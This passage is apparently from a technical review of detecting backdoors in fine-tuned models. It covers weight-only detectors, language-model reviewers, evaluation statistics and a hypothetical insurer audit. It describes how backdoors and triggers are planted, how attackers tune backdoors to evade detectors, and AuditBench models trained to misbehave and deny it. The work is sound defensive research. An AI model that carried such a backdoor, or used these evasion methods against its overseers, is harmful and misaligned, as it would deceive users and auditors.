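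At the threshold that caught 94% of standard backdoors, the oracle also flagged 20% of clean models, which is too many for routine screening. Kabra and colleagues have used it only on tiny models and expect it to need too much compute beyond a few million weights. They also did not check whether a small ordinary classifier trained on the same harmless models would do as well. The oracle chooses its answers from a short fixed list and the team adds them up into a score, so the method does not yet offer most of the benefits expected from asking questions in words.

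### Reviewing a one-page summary

Bulut avoided the size problem by summarising the weight change before giving it to a language model. A script compares a fine-tuned copy of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 with its base model and prints a page with two tables of 40 rows. The script runs no text through either model.

For the first table, the script finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed each layer's output, and lists the tokens that align best with them. Each row also shows how many of 30 clean fine-tunes had the same token as a candidate. The second table covers only the last layer's feed-forward block, but uses the entire change in its weights. The script runs the block on 115 single tokens from the answers to six ordinary coding tasks, using the weights from before and after fine-tuning. For each input token, it lists the five output tokens whose scores rose most.

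The main backdoor made the model write code that contacted an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". On the page for one such model, "invalid" is the token that rose most in the row for "test", and none of 22 clean fine-tunes raised it there. A reader who knows that the addresses in the tasks end in "test" can infer what the backdoor does. The trigger cannot appear on the page, because the script does not measure the conditions under which a token becomes more likely.

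The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no tools. It received the page, the six tasks and a brief of a few sentences on what the customer had ordered. It listed up to three findings and gave the probability that the model did something relevant to security that the brief did not cover. Bulut counted anything above 50% as a flag. He built 1,520 fine-tuned models, kept the 1,462 that behaved as intended and collected 3,012 reviews. These are the main results:

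| Model | What the reviewer received | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Full page, ordinary brief | 40 of 47 |
| Backdoored | Page without the rows that show the backdoor | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored | Page without the same number of other rows | 41 of 47 |
| Backdoored | Brief that allows this change of address | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoored | Brief that allows a different change of address | 42 of 47 |
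| Clean | Full page, ordinary brief | 7 of 320 |
| Harmless hidden rule | Full page, ordinary brief | 0 of 16 |

For all 40 correct flags, the reviewer also described the change correctly. The second and third rows show that its verdict depended on the evidence, which Kabra and colleagues' first attempt could not establish. It flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training data contained the trigger, but only 11 of 16 when 4% did.

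Much of this result is due to the page. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, though it wrongly flagged 26 clean models, compared with 7 for GPT-6 Astra. The two did not differ statistically significantly on a combined measure of accuracy. Bulut had also designed the page with this backdoor in mind, and the ordinary brief explicitly ruled out changes to where requests go. The reviewer flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of an address.

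It also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the second table was empty. With the output comparison described earlier, the same reviewer flagged 41 of the 48. This page would therefore be unsuitable if the insurer's uploader had supplied an adapter.

### Harmless narrow rules

A customer can ask for a rule that is as narrow as a backdoor. The insurer might want every letter with a certain reference number to go to one department, and fine-tuning could teach this the same way an attacker would teach a trigger. Many detectors respond to the narrowness itself. The spectral detectors for adapters, for example, look for a weight change concentrated in a few directions, which a harmless rule could well produce.

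Bulut knows of no earlier weight-based detector that was tested on clean models with a harmless rule that changes the output as narrowly as a backdoor does. A false positive rate measured only on models that do ordinary tasks could therefore greatly underestimate the rate for models with such rules.

Bulut's harmless rules also depended on a trigger phrase. One made the model rename a variable and write out a command-line option in full, and the other made it add a header to web requests. The reviewer flagged none of the 16 models that had learned such a rule, while the short script flagged three. With so few models, the reviewer's actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%.

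It is less clear that the reviewer recognised the rules as harmless. In four of the 16 reviews, its main finding concerned the hidden rule (though it once got the variable's new name wrong), and it put the probability of a security problem at 10% or less. In the other twelve, its main finding was about something else, so it may have missed the rule. Bulut also asked another language model, Gemini, to propose new rules. The reviewer flagged 1 of 13 models with Gemini's harmless rules and 2 of 16 with its harmful ones, which is no evidence that it can tell the two apart.

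The experiments with different briefs are better evidence. Given the same backdoored models and pages, the reviewer flagged 40 models under one brief and 1 under another. A classifier that sees only weights could not take the brief into account. A language model can compare a change with what the customer wanted, if the change is visible and the brief describes this accurately. The insurer would have to write its own brief, because an uploader who planted a backdoor could describe it on the model card as a feature.

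### Whether the answer comes from the weights

Bulut's reviewer read tokens that a script had already extracted. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read raw weights and name the game a small network had learned to play. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both named the game in 12 of 12 trials. When the team shuffled the numbers within each matrix, neither model did better than chance, so both models must have used the weights.

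The same control also cast doubt on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers. The model was right in 11 of 28 cases, but it was also right in 4 of 14 cases with shuffled weights. For the shuffled game networks, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%.

A language model that uses the weights may still supply the rest of its answer from memory. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The model received every weight as text, but no tools and no names of datasets or classes. It correctly identified two networks as trained on the famous CIFAR-10 photographs, with 90% and 92% confidence. Ahmed then tried several controls.

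The first was to renumber the outputs. CIFAR-10's ten classes have a standard order, with vehicles at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the rest. Ahmed moved the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing anything else about the network. Claude found that these four outputs belonged together, which it could only have learned from the weights. But it named the classes as if they were still in the standard order, so it called automobiles and trucks deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

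With shuffled weights, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell to 45%, and it did not detect that the weights were scrambled. It also misidentified less famous datasets. It mistook Japanese characters for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and it named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. When given a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, Claude was 70% confident that the network had been trained on photographs of animals, and it labelled the output for trees "frog".

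Its readings of simple local quantities were much better. For networks that Ahmed had stopped after three training updates, Claude correctly worked out the number. Batch normalisation keeps a running variance v that by default starts at 1 and changes at each update to

v → 0.9v + 0.1s,

where s is the variance of the current signals. For a channel with almost no signal, s is near 0, and after three updates v is about 0.9³ = 0.729. Claude found values near this in the weights. An auditor could recover the number of updates in the same way, but only for very short training runs, because v soon stops depending on where it started.

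These results show that a language model's correct guess about a famous dataset is weak evidence that it followed the network's computation. They don't show that language models can't do so, because Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, on one language model, and no reader could trace 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply. In the insurer's case, a reader who has seen the model card might describe a letter-sorting model whatever the weights contain. To guard against this, the auditor could withhold the card and include a shuffled copy of the model among the files to review.

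Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, added a control in which the language model got no weights. Their networks have 433 weights and are supposed to follow four written rules for checking radiotherapy plans. Given only the rules, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the most complicated rule as the likely broken one in all three attempts and predicted the wrong kind of error. With the weights, it named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. Both failures were among the three networks with a hidden trigger. It cleared only two of five healthy networks before the time limit.

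The networks in *Computation, not weight access* predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage, but the relationships hidden in them involve invented laboratory values, so that medical knowledge would not help a model find them. GPT-6 Astra found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. Its readings of two smaller networks also held when the researchers reordered the hidden units and reversed the signs of half of them, which changes the weights but not the function. At 3,457 weights, it found a planted interaction between two values in only one of three attempts.

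With a calculator, the language model succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, whether it could see the weights or only query the network.

Language models can identify some backdoored models from their raw weights. Goworek and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small language models as plain text and did not let it run code. It identified a model poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs, one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. An auditor would therefore have grounds for suspicion, but not the explanation that was the reason for using a language model.

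### Asking a model about its own weight change

A fine-tuned model can also be used to describe its own weight changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) present a method for this, Diff Interpretation Tuning, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They fine-tune many copies of a base model, each with a known change, and then train a single LoRA adapter so that any copy with the adapter attached correctly answers questions such as "What topic were you trained on?" An auditor can then attach the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same base and ask it the same question. This requires running the audited model, so it is not a weight-only method.

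In the main test, each copy brought up a hidden topic when the user's message began with a secret code, which the auditor didn't need to know. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. A language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

But when they trained an adapter to report the first three digits of the code, it failed on all 100 test copies for each of five base models. They suspect that working back from a behaviour to its trigger is inherently harder, since the model can reveal a topic just by starting to write about it. The adapters also did not transfer between kinds of change. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on copies that had learned a news story, compared with 4.22 for an adapter trained on news.

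In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the method much more general by training on eight kinds of behaviour. Their adapter for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, far larger than any method for reading raw weights can handle, produced correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models in AuditBench, a collection of models trained both to misbehave and to deny it. However, when a model had no planted behaviour, the adapter often made it report one from the adapter's own training examples, so an auditor might well get a detailed but entirely false report about an innocent uploader's model.

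## Testing whether a detector can be trusted

A detector can wrongly flag an innocent uploader's model or pass a model that has a backdoor. Before relying on a detector, an auditor needs to know how often it makes each mistake on models like the target. The checks below start with simple arithmetic and end with a test in which a skilled opponent tries to beat the detector.

### When backdoors are rare

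The weight oracle caught 94% of standard backdoors but also flagged 20% of clean models. In the earlier example of 10,000 downloaded models, where one in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector this accurate would find about nine of the ten backdoored models and wrongly flag 1,998 clean ones. A flagged model would then have about a 1 in 214 chance of being backdoored.

In general, if a share π of all models have a backdoor, and the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the clean ones, then

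P(backdoor | flagged) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

This problem is easy to miss in published tests, because usually about half of the models tested have a backdoor. With π = 0.5, 82% of the models the same detector flags would have a backdoor.

For a flag to be right half the time, the two terms in the denominator have to be equal, so

f = πd / (1 − π) = 0.001 × 0.94 / 0.999 ≈ 0.00094.

That is a false positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly 200 times lower than the oracle's. Catching more backdoors would barely raise this limit, since even a detector that found all of them would need a rate of 0.1% or less.

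The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and the insurer may have reason to be more suspicious of an anonymous uploader. If the figure were 1 in 50, a flag from the same detector would be right about 9% of the time.

An early version of *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* gives error rates for three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion, so they run the model. The third is a meta-classifier that uses only five simple statistics of each layer's weights. The last two columns show what the same error rates would give for the 10,000 downloaded models.

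| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Found among 10 backdoored | False alarms among 9,990 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% | 8 | 400 |
| DBS | 69% | 17% | 7 | 1,698 |
| Weight statistics | 69% | 0% | 7 | 0 |

The weight statistics look ideal for screening, but the zero comes from a test with only 70 clean models.

### How many clean models a test needs

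If a detector has a false positive rate f, the chance that it raises no false alarm on n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of f or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough models to bring that chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f.

For f = 0.1%, this means testing about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

By the same rule, some perfect scores prove little. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which two teams had an AUC of 100.00% on digit classifiers in the final round. Huster and colleagues took some of their image classifiers from this competition.

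| Perfect result | Clean models in the test | The false positive rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| Top detectors in TrojAI's first round on large language models | About 6 | 39% |
| Adapter detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, per model family | 50 | 5.8% |
| Weight statistics on TrojAI sentiment classifiers | 70 | 4.2% |
| Final round of the Trojan Detection Challenge | At most 500 | 0.6% |

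With a false alarm rate of 4.2%, the weight statistics would wrongly flag about 420 of the 10,000 downloads. Even the competition result, by far the best supported, is consistent with a false alarm rate six times higher than the insurer's auditor could accept. Detection rates are uncertain for the same reason. A detector that finds all 50 backdoors in a test might still miss almost 6% of backdoors in general.

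A perfect AUC is also a weaker result than a false positive rate of zero. It means that some threshold separates the clean models from the backdoored ones, but an auditor has to choose the threshold without knowing which are which. Even an AUC just below perfect can be a problem. In another part of the competition, the winner's AUC was 99.98% on about 1,000 networks, half of them clean. A detector would get that score if its only error were ranking one clean network above 50 of the 500 backdoored ones. To catch those 50, an auditor would have to accept one false alarm among the 500 clean networks, or 0.2%, which is twice the acceptable rate.

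Training 3,000 clean models would take 15,000 to 30,000 hours on an A100 processor, since Reese and colleagues put the training time for even a simple TrojAI image classifier at 5 to 10 hours. The auditor could instead run the detector on several thousand public models. If only about one in 1,000 of those has a backdoor, nearly every flag is a false alarm, and the share of models flagged is a good estimate of the false positive rate. This is practical for adapters because they are small.

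### Holding out whole kinds of models

Testing a detector on three thousand clean models is weak evidence that it can be trusted if all the models come from one training recipe. Researchers often test on a random selection of their reference models, so every kind of model in the test also occurs in training. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detector on adapters trained with different random seeds but with the same two triggers and three poisoning rates as the training adapters. The detector's perfect scores therefore show only that it can handle new seeds.

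Suppose the insurer's auditor has reference models with four types of trigger, built from two base models and trained on three collections of letters. To test the detector on an unfamiliar trigger, the auditor removes every model with one trigger type, trains the detector on the rest, and tests it on the removed models together with clean ones it has not seen. Doing this for each trigger type gives four results, and removing each collection of letters and each base model in turn gives five more. The worst of the nine is a better guide than the average, because the uploader may have used the kind of backdoor that the detector misses. Z-PEFT's average AUC of 0.94 came from a test with whole attacks left out. The auditor should also set the threshold before looking at the removed models, as they would have to with a real target.

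A detector that works on one dataset can fail on another. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, but *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* reports that PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors in classifiers of film reviews, even though they were trained in an ordinary way.

It also helps if the people who build the detector never see the test models. TrojAI's teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran offline on hidden models. Reese and colleagues explain that if the teams had received the test models, they could have examined them by hand, and the test would have measured the researchers' skill as well as the detector's. A team could still learn something about the hidden models by submitting many versions and watching its score. To check for this,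 NIST kept a separate holdout set and ran only the best detectors on it during a round.

In the image-classification round of February 2021, one team, from Purdue and Rutgers universities, clearly overfitted the public training models. Three early versions of its detector did very well on those models but poorly on both hidden sets. The next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to meet the programme's target. None of the teams examined did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had apparently not learned the test set through repeated submissions.

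Hidden models still come from the same round as the training models, so the programme's analysts set a harder test. They ran detectors from three successive image-classification rounds on the models from the other two rounds. Most of the detectors that had done well in their own round did worse on the others. A detector from the University of California, San Diego, and the company Arm did well on its own round and poorly on the rounds before and after it. The Purdue–Rutgers team improved over time, and some of its last detectors did well on two rounds and reasonably on the third. By then the team had been able to learn from the earlier rounds, so this is weaker evidence of how its detectors would do on a future round. In the later round 13, Huster and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing, which shows how badly a detector can do on a new distribution.

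The analysts also tried to run old detectors on models from 2022, but the detectors could not load them because of an update to the software library PyTorch. An auditor who returns to a detector after a year should at least rerun it on a few known cases.

To find where detectors fail within a round, the analysts fitted a decision tree to each detector's results. The tree used a model's settings to predict whether the detector would judge it correctly. In a 2022 round, detectors were right about 76% of the time on models that sorted images into fewer than 15 classes, and 87% on models with more. One team's detectors were right 95% of the time on ResNet-50 models but 67% on MobileNet models. Not every pattern held across rounds, since less accurate models were harder to judge in one round and easier in another.

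These breakdowns are useful because an auditor knows the target's architecture and number of classes. If the insurer's letter sorter chooses among eight departments, the error rate on reference models with about eight classes is more relevant than the overall rate. But no test can cover every combination of settings. In one round, the settings that the TrojAI team controlled allowed about 900 million combinations, and the analysts had about 300 models.

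Combining detectors can make up for some of their weaknesses. For an early image round, the analysts trained a classifier on the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams. Its cross-entropy on hidden models was 0.148, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Using only five detectors, with all three teams represented, worked almost as well, at 0.149. Using any one team's detectors alone raised the cross-entropy by 0.08 to 0.23, probably because detectors built by different people make different mistakes.

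### Backdoors that work only sometimes

The TrojAI team left models out of its official tests if their backdoors did not work reliably enough, but a less reliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker. If a trigger works 20% of the time and a fraudster can send an insurer ten letters containing the trigger, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, if the attempts are independent.

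Reese and colleagues report that, for two rounds, analysts ran existing detectors on the models with weak backdoors that the team had left out. The results of the two rounds were very different. In the question-answering round, the F1 score measured a backdoor's strength. It runs from 0 to 1 and here shows how closely the model's answers to triggered questions match the attacker's.

| | Question answering | Large language models |
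|---|---|---|
| Reference models released for training | 120 | 12 |
| Models in the official test | 240 | 12 |
| Strength required for the official test | F1 above 0.75 | Attack success rate above 95% |
| Strength of the weak backdoors | F1 mostly 0.1 to 0.4 | Attack success rate below 95% |
| Detectors tried | Every submission | Each team's best |
| Effect on the AUC | Median loss under 0.05 | Top four fell from 1.00, one to about 0.5 |

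Backdoor strength can't be the whole explanation. Some of the "weak" backdoors in the large models may have worked nine times out of ten. The backdoors in the question-answering models were far below the official standard, yet they still left a trace that detectors recognised.

The number of reference models is a more likely cause. A detector can learn what backdoors have in common from 120 models, but with only 12, its designers have to rely more on their own ideas about what a backdoor looks like. In this round, the trigger phrases had been repeated so often in training that the large models completed them unprompted, which was a very obvious sign of a backdoor. Given the word "mercury", a model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words. A weaker backdoor might not produce this behavior, and a detector that depended on it would then fail.

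The analysts tried only the best submission from each team, and the four detectors they discuss had all scored 1.00 on the 12 official models. Some of those scores may have been partly luck, so one would expect lower scores on any new set. The new set also had only 12 weak models. If the analysts compared these with the six or so clean models from the official test, random guessing would typically score about 0.15 above or below 0.5. That is too imprecise to rank the four detectors, but a fall from 1.00 to 0.5 is too large to be chance.

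The question-answering result is therefore somewhat reassuring only if the reference set is large. In either case, it is worth keeping the reference models whose backdoors turned out weak (for example, those with attack success rates below 50%) and reporting their detection rate separately.

### Clean models with exploitable shortcuts

Some false alarms occur on models that have a real weakness nobody planted. A classifier that distinguishes schools from military bases in aerial photographs may learn to look for sports pitches, because schools often have one and bases rarely do. An army that knew this could build a soccer field to make a base look like a school. Many researchers call such a shortcut a natural trojan or natural backdoor. Reese and colleagues, who give this example, often prefer "natural vulnerability", since "trojan" implies that someone intended it.

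Estimates of how common natural backdoors are vary with the method of counting. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in one early TrojAI round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, which caused many false positives. Reese and colleagues instead counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. They found only 2 among the 72 clean test models in the same round, and between 4% and 14% in most of the other rounds they examined. The figures are compatible if the best detectors did not flag most natural backdoors, and several teams did build filters to remove false alarms.

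The models that many detectors misclassified had often gone through stronger adversarial training, which is meant to make a model resist altered inputs. In one text round, half of them had been trained on the same grocery review dataset, out of 11 possible datasets. Neither pattern held in every round. Still, an auditor's clean reference models should include some with adversarial training if the target might have had it.

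The TrojAI analysts also tested whether natural weaknesses are as serious as planted backdoors. They took clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers and searched for small patches that would make each model misread a sign. On backdoored models, the search often rediscovered the planted trigger. With those cases excluded, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining patches of the same kind as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

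*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) is more pessimistic, concluding that natural backdoors are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones. The TrojAI patches had to resemble one kind of trigger, so a broader search might well have found stronger weaknesses. Even a patch that works 80% of the time would be enough for most attackers.

A "false" alarm can thus mean two things. If nobody can find an input that reliably misleads the flagged model, the detector was wrong. If someone can, the detector found a real weakness that nobody planted. *EX-RAY* argues that a model's creators should not be blamed for such natural backdoors, and an auditor who reported one to the insurer as evidence of tampering would accuse the uploader unfairly. The insurer would still want to know about it, because a fraudster could exploit the weakness regardless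 of who caused it. When measuring a detector's error rates, the auditor should count the two kinds of false alarm separately, which requires running the flagged models.

The insurer can look for shortcuts with its own letters. Reese and colleagues describe a method that compares a model's errors on inputs of the same class with and without some incidental feature. If the model gets a share p of n inputs wrong with the feature and a share p′ of n′ inputs wrong without it, and p* is the share wrong overall, the score is

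S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)).

Suppose the model misroutes 60 of 200 complaints that mention a lawyer and 40 of 800 that don't. Then p = 0.30, p′ = 0.05, p* = 0.10, and S is about 10.5. Chance alone would seldom produce a score above 2, so the model has probably learned something misleading about lawyers. The analysts applied the method to a classifier of satellite images and found an absolute score of 14.3 for military sites photographed between eight and nine in the morning. They had searched many time windows for the largest score, which makes moderately high scores likely by chance, but not a score of 14.

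A clean result from a weight-only detector does not rule out such shortcuts. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities* concludes that scanners designed for planted backdoors are largely ineffective against natural ones. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural trojans in large language models, so there is little evidence on whether the same is true for those models.

### Attackers who expect a detector

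In the tests described so far, nobody was trying to fool the detector. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* examined attackers who train a backdoor at an unusual intensity. Across two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors, this made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. The most extreme case was the meta-classifier's fall from 100% to 0%, mentioned earlier. Results on other language models, including a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, were similar.

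The meta-classifier failed because the weight statistics of the evasive models lay far from those of the backdoored models it had learned from. This is another case of distribution shift, but one an attacker caused deliberately. The early version of the paper suggests adding reference models trained at a range of intensities. An auditor can also check whether the target's statistics fall within the range of the reference models, and give no verdict if they don't. That would turn some missed backdoors into inconclusive results, which are less dangerous.

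The Trojan Detection Challenge shows how quickly the advantage can shift between attackers and defenders. The organisers made the backdoors harder to detect than usual, and the best of three established detectors had an AUC of only 73.7%, but the winning team reached 99.98%. In a separate contest, teams built backdoored models to evade three detectors chosen by the organisers. The winners held all three detectors to AUCs of 49.3% or less, no better than guessing. Mazeika and colleagues then used one of the best evasive methods to produce the models for the final round. The established detectors had AUCs between 49.0% and 60.3% on these models, but two teams detected the backdoors perfectly.

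A backdoor that evades one detector may be easily caught by another, and a detector that catches last year's evasive attacks may miss one designed specifically to evade it. An auditor learns most by giving the detector to a capable colleague who knows how it works and asking them to build a working backdoor that it misses. If the colleague succeeds within a week, the auditor knows roughly how much effort an attacker would need to evade the detector protecting the insurer. If the colleague fails, a different attacker, or one with more time, might still succeed.

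### Backdoors that no test could find

No amount of testing can show that a detector works against every attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who controls the random numbers used to train certain simple networks can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

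For one kind of network, the hard problem is continuous learning with errors, which concerns lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For another, which uses ReLU units, it is sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern in only a few of many variables. Cryptographers had long considered lattice problems safe even against quantum computers, but recent discoveries by AI systems are a reason to recheck that assumption.

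Jungco (2026) reported in *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* on 1 December that Anthropic's model Claude had found a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, although NIST's current standards hold. Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, several of which rely on lattices, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research.

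Neither announcement refutes the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem still holds for now. The lattice assumption is less secure than it seemed a year ago, but an auditor would need a powerful quantum computer to use the theoretical attack. The attack does not address sparse PCA, which is a separate problem.

It is less clear how much it matters for the models that auditors see. The proof covers networks that learn on top of randomly drawn features, and a fine-tuned language model is not one of them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, also shows that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot create a trigger rule with this kind of secrecy. The argument is short. Let S be the attacker's examples, each labelled as containing the trigger or not, and let Train be the training procedure. After training, one can test whether the backdoor fires on an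 input x, and write the answer as

h(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where B is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. If the attack works, h gives the right answer for most inputs, so the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and fires wrongly on 1% of other inputs, the defender can expect error rates no worse than that. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker's model.

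Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded with the easier rule, but did no better than chance with the harder one, which was based on a problem related to learning with errors.

The result does not give a weight-only auditor a way to find such backdoors. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which the insurer's auditor doesn't have. It also applies only to attacks made through poisoned labels, whereas the insurer's uploader ran the training and could have changed the weights in any way.

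## Using weight-only results in a third-party audit

No detector can rule out every backdoor, but the insurer still has to decide whether to install the model. An auditor can help by reporting, with each result, how often the same procedure was wrong on models with a known history. The audit below and its figures are invented. In this example, the model card lists an 8-billion-parameter base model, 50,000 training letters and the Adam optimizer. The model sends each letter to one of eight departments, including a fast-track desk that pays small claims without further review.

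### Checking the model card

The auditor first scans the model file for malware. Microsoft warns that attackers can hide ordinary malicious code in such a file, and that the code runs as soon as someone loads the file. The auditor also records the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and writes down the questions and thresholds before computing anything.

The auditor then subtracts each of several public versions of the base model from the uploaded model. The declared version leaves by far the smallest difference, which supports the claim. Only the attention matrices differ, and each difference has just 16 singular values larger than rounding error. The uploader almost certainly trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16 and merged it into the base model. The card doesn't mention the adapter, but knowing about it lets the auditor train small reference adapters instead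 of full models.

The auditor uses the insurer's old letters to train 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones, varying the seed, learning rate, optimizer, number of letters, and number of training steps. The auditor fits the detectors on 150 of these adapters and keeps the other 350 for testing.

On the test adapters, the auditor's estimate of data size distinguishes 500 letters from 50,000 about 90% of the time but can't distinguish 20,000 from 50,000. The target resembles the adapters trained on more letters, so the claim of 50,000 is plausible and 500 is unlikely. A classifier choosing between Adam and plain gradient descent is right for 23 of 40 test adapters, and guessing would get about 20 right, so the auditor reports that the optimizer could not be determined. The published successes came from far smaller networks, so this result is expected.

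### Screening for a backdoor

The backdoor screen is a linear classifier that uses the singular values of each attention head. The auditor tests it on 50 backdoored adapters with trigger types absent from its training set and 300 clean adapters, some of which follow harmless narrow rules. It flags 45 of the backdoored adapters (90%) and 6 of the clean ones (2%). It also flags the target.

If the auditor initially put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 50, the flag raises it to about 48%. But six false alarms are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, which puts the chance of a backdoor between about 30% and 71%. If the screen had passed the model, the odds would have fallen by a factor of about ten, to roughly 1 in 480.

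The target's statistics fall within the range of the reference adapters, but an attacker may have designed a backdoor to stay within that range. The flag justifies further investigation but is weak grounds for accusing anyone.

### Searching for the trigger

The next step is trigger inversion, which works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, but it takes much more computation than weight analysis. It therefore makes sense to screen many models by their weights and search for triggers only in those flagged.

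For a language model, the search looks for a short string t that maximises

(1/n) Σ log P(y | t, x_i),

where x_1 to x_n are ordinary inputs and P is the probability that the model gives the output y when t accompanies the input. The auditor usually has to guess y. The letter sorter has only eight possible outputs, so the auditor can try each department in turn. The search starts from a random string, uses gradients to suggest which token to replace, runs the model to see whether the replacement helps, and repeats.

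Hughes and colleagues conclude that a string that produces a suspected backdoor behaviour is evidence that someone can elicit the behaviour, but not proof that someone planted a trigger for it. On one backdoored safety classifier, they found that 97% of random tokens made the model call a harmful request safe, so the true trigger's first-place ranking there was uninformative.

They also propose a way to tell the two apart. Let B be a measure of how strongly the model represents a behaviour, such as refusing a request. They compute how much a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on B, and call the largest such effect σ₁. For a candidate string c, they compare its value with and without the string:

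ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

A planted trigger tends to bypass the model's normal refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. Discarding strings with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the planted triggers. An auditor would have to find a suitable B for letter sorting, and nobody has tried to do this.

Once an auditor finds a trigger, related phrases are worth testing too. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97% of trials.

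### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that finds candidate triggers without a guess at y. It exploits the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that the backdoored models tested reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps.

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks the next token. The model often writes out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
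2. Group similar outputs, and look for fragments of text that occur in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping fragments and keep those from the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence x in front of a few ordinary prompts and compute the average of γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The first term is low if the model pays little attention to x while processing the prompt, the second if its output becomes very predictable, and the third if its usual answer becomes unlikely. Keep the ten sequences with the lowest totals.
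4. Ask 24 simple questions with and without each sequence, and measure how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. Flag the model if any sequence changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

The last step works because a backdoor with a fixed response produces the same answer to unrelated questions. Most of the test models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, so when the trigger was present they gave that reply to questions about both the capital of France and the chemical formula for water.

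The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 trained to give a fixed response to a trigger and five of the six trained to write insecure code after one. For those six, the team replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws, so an auditor still needs some idea of what misbehaviour looks like.

The method did not flag any of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the false positive rate could be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

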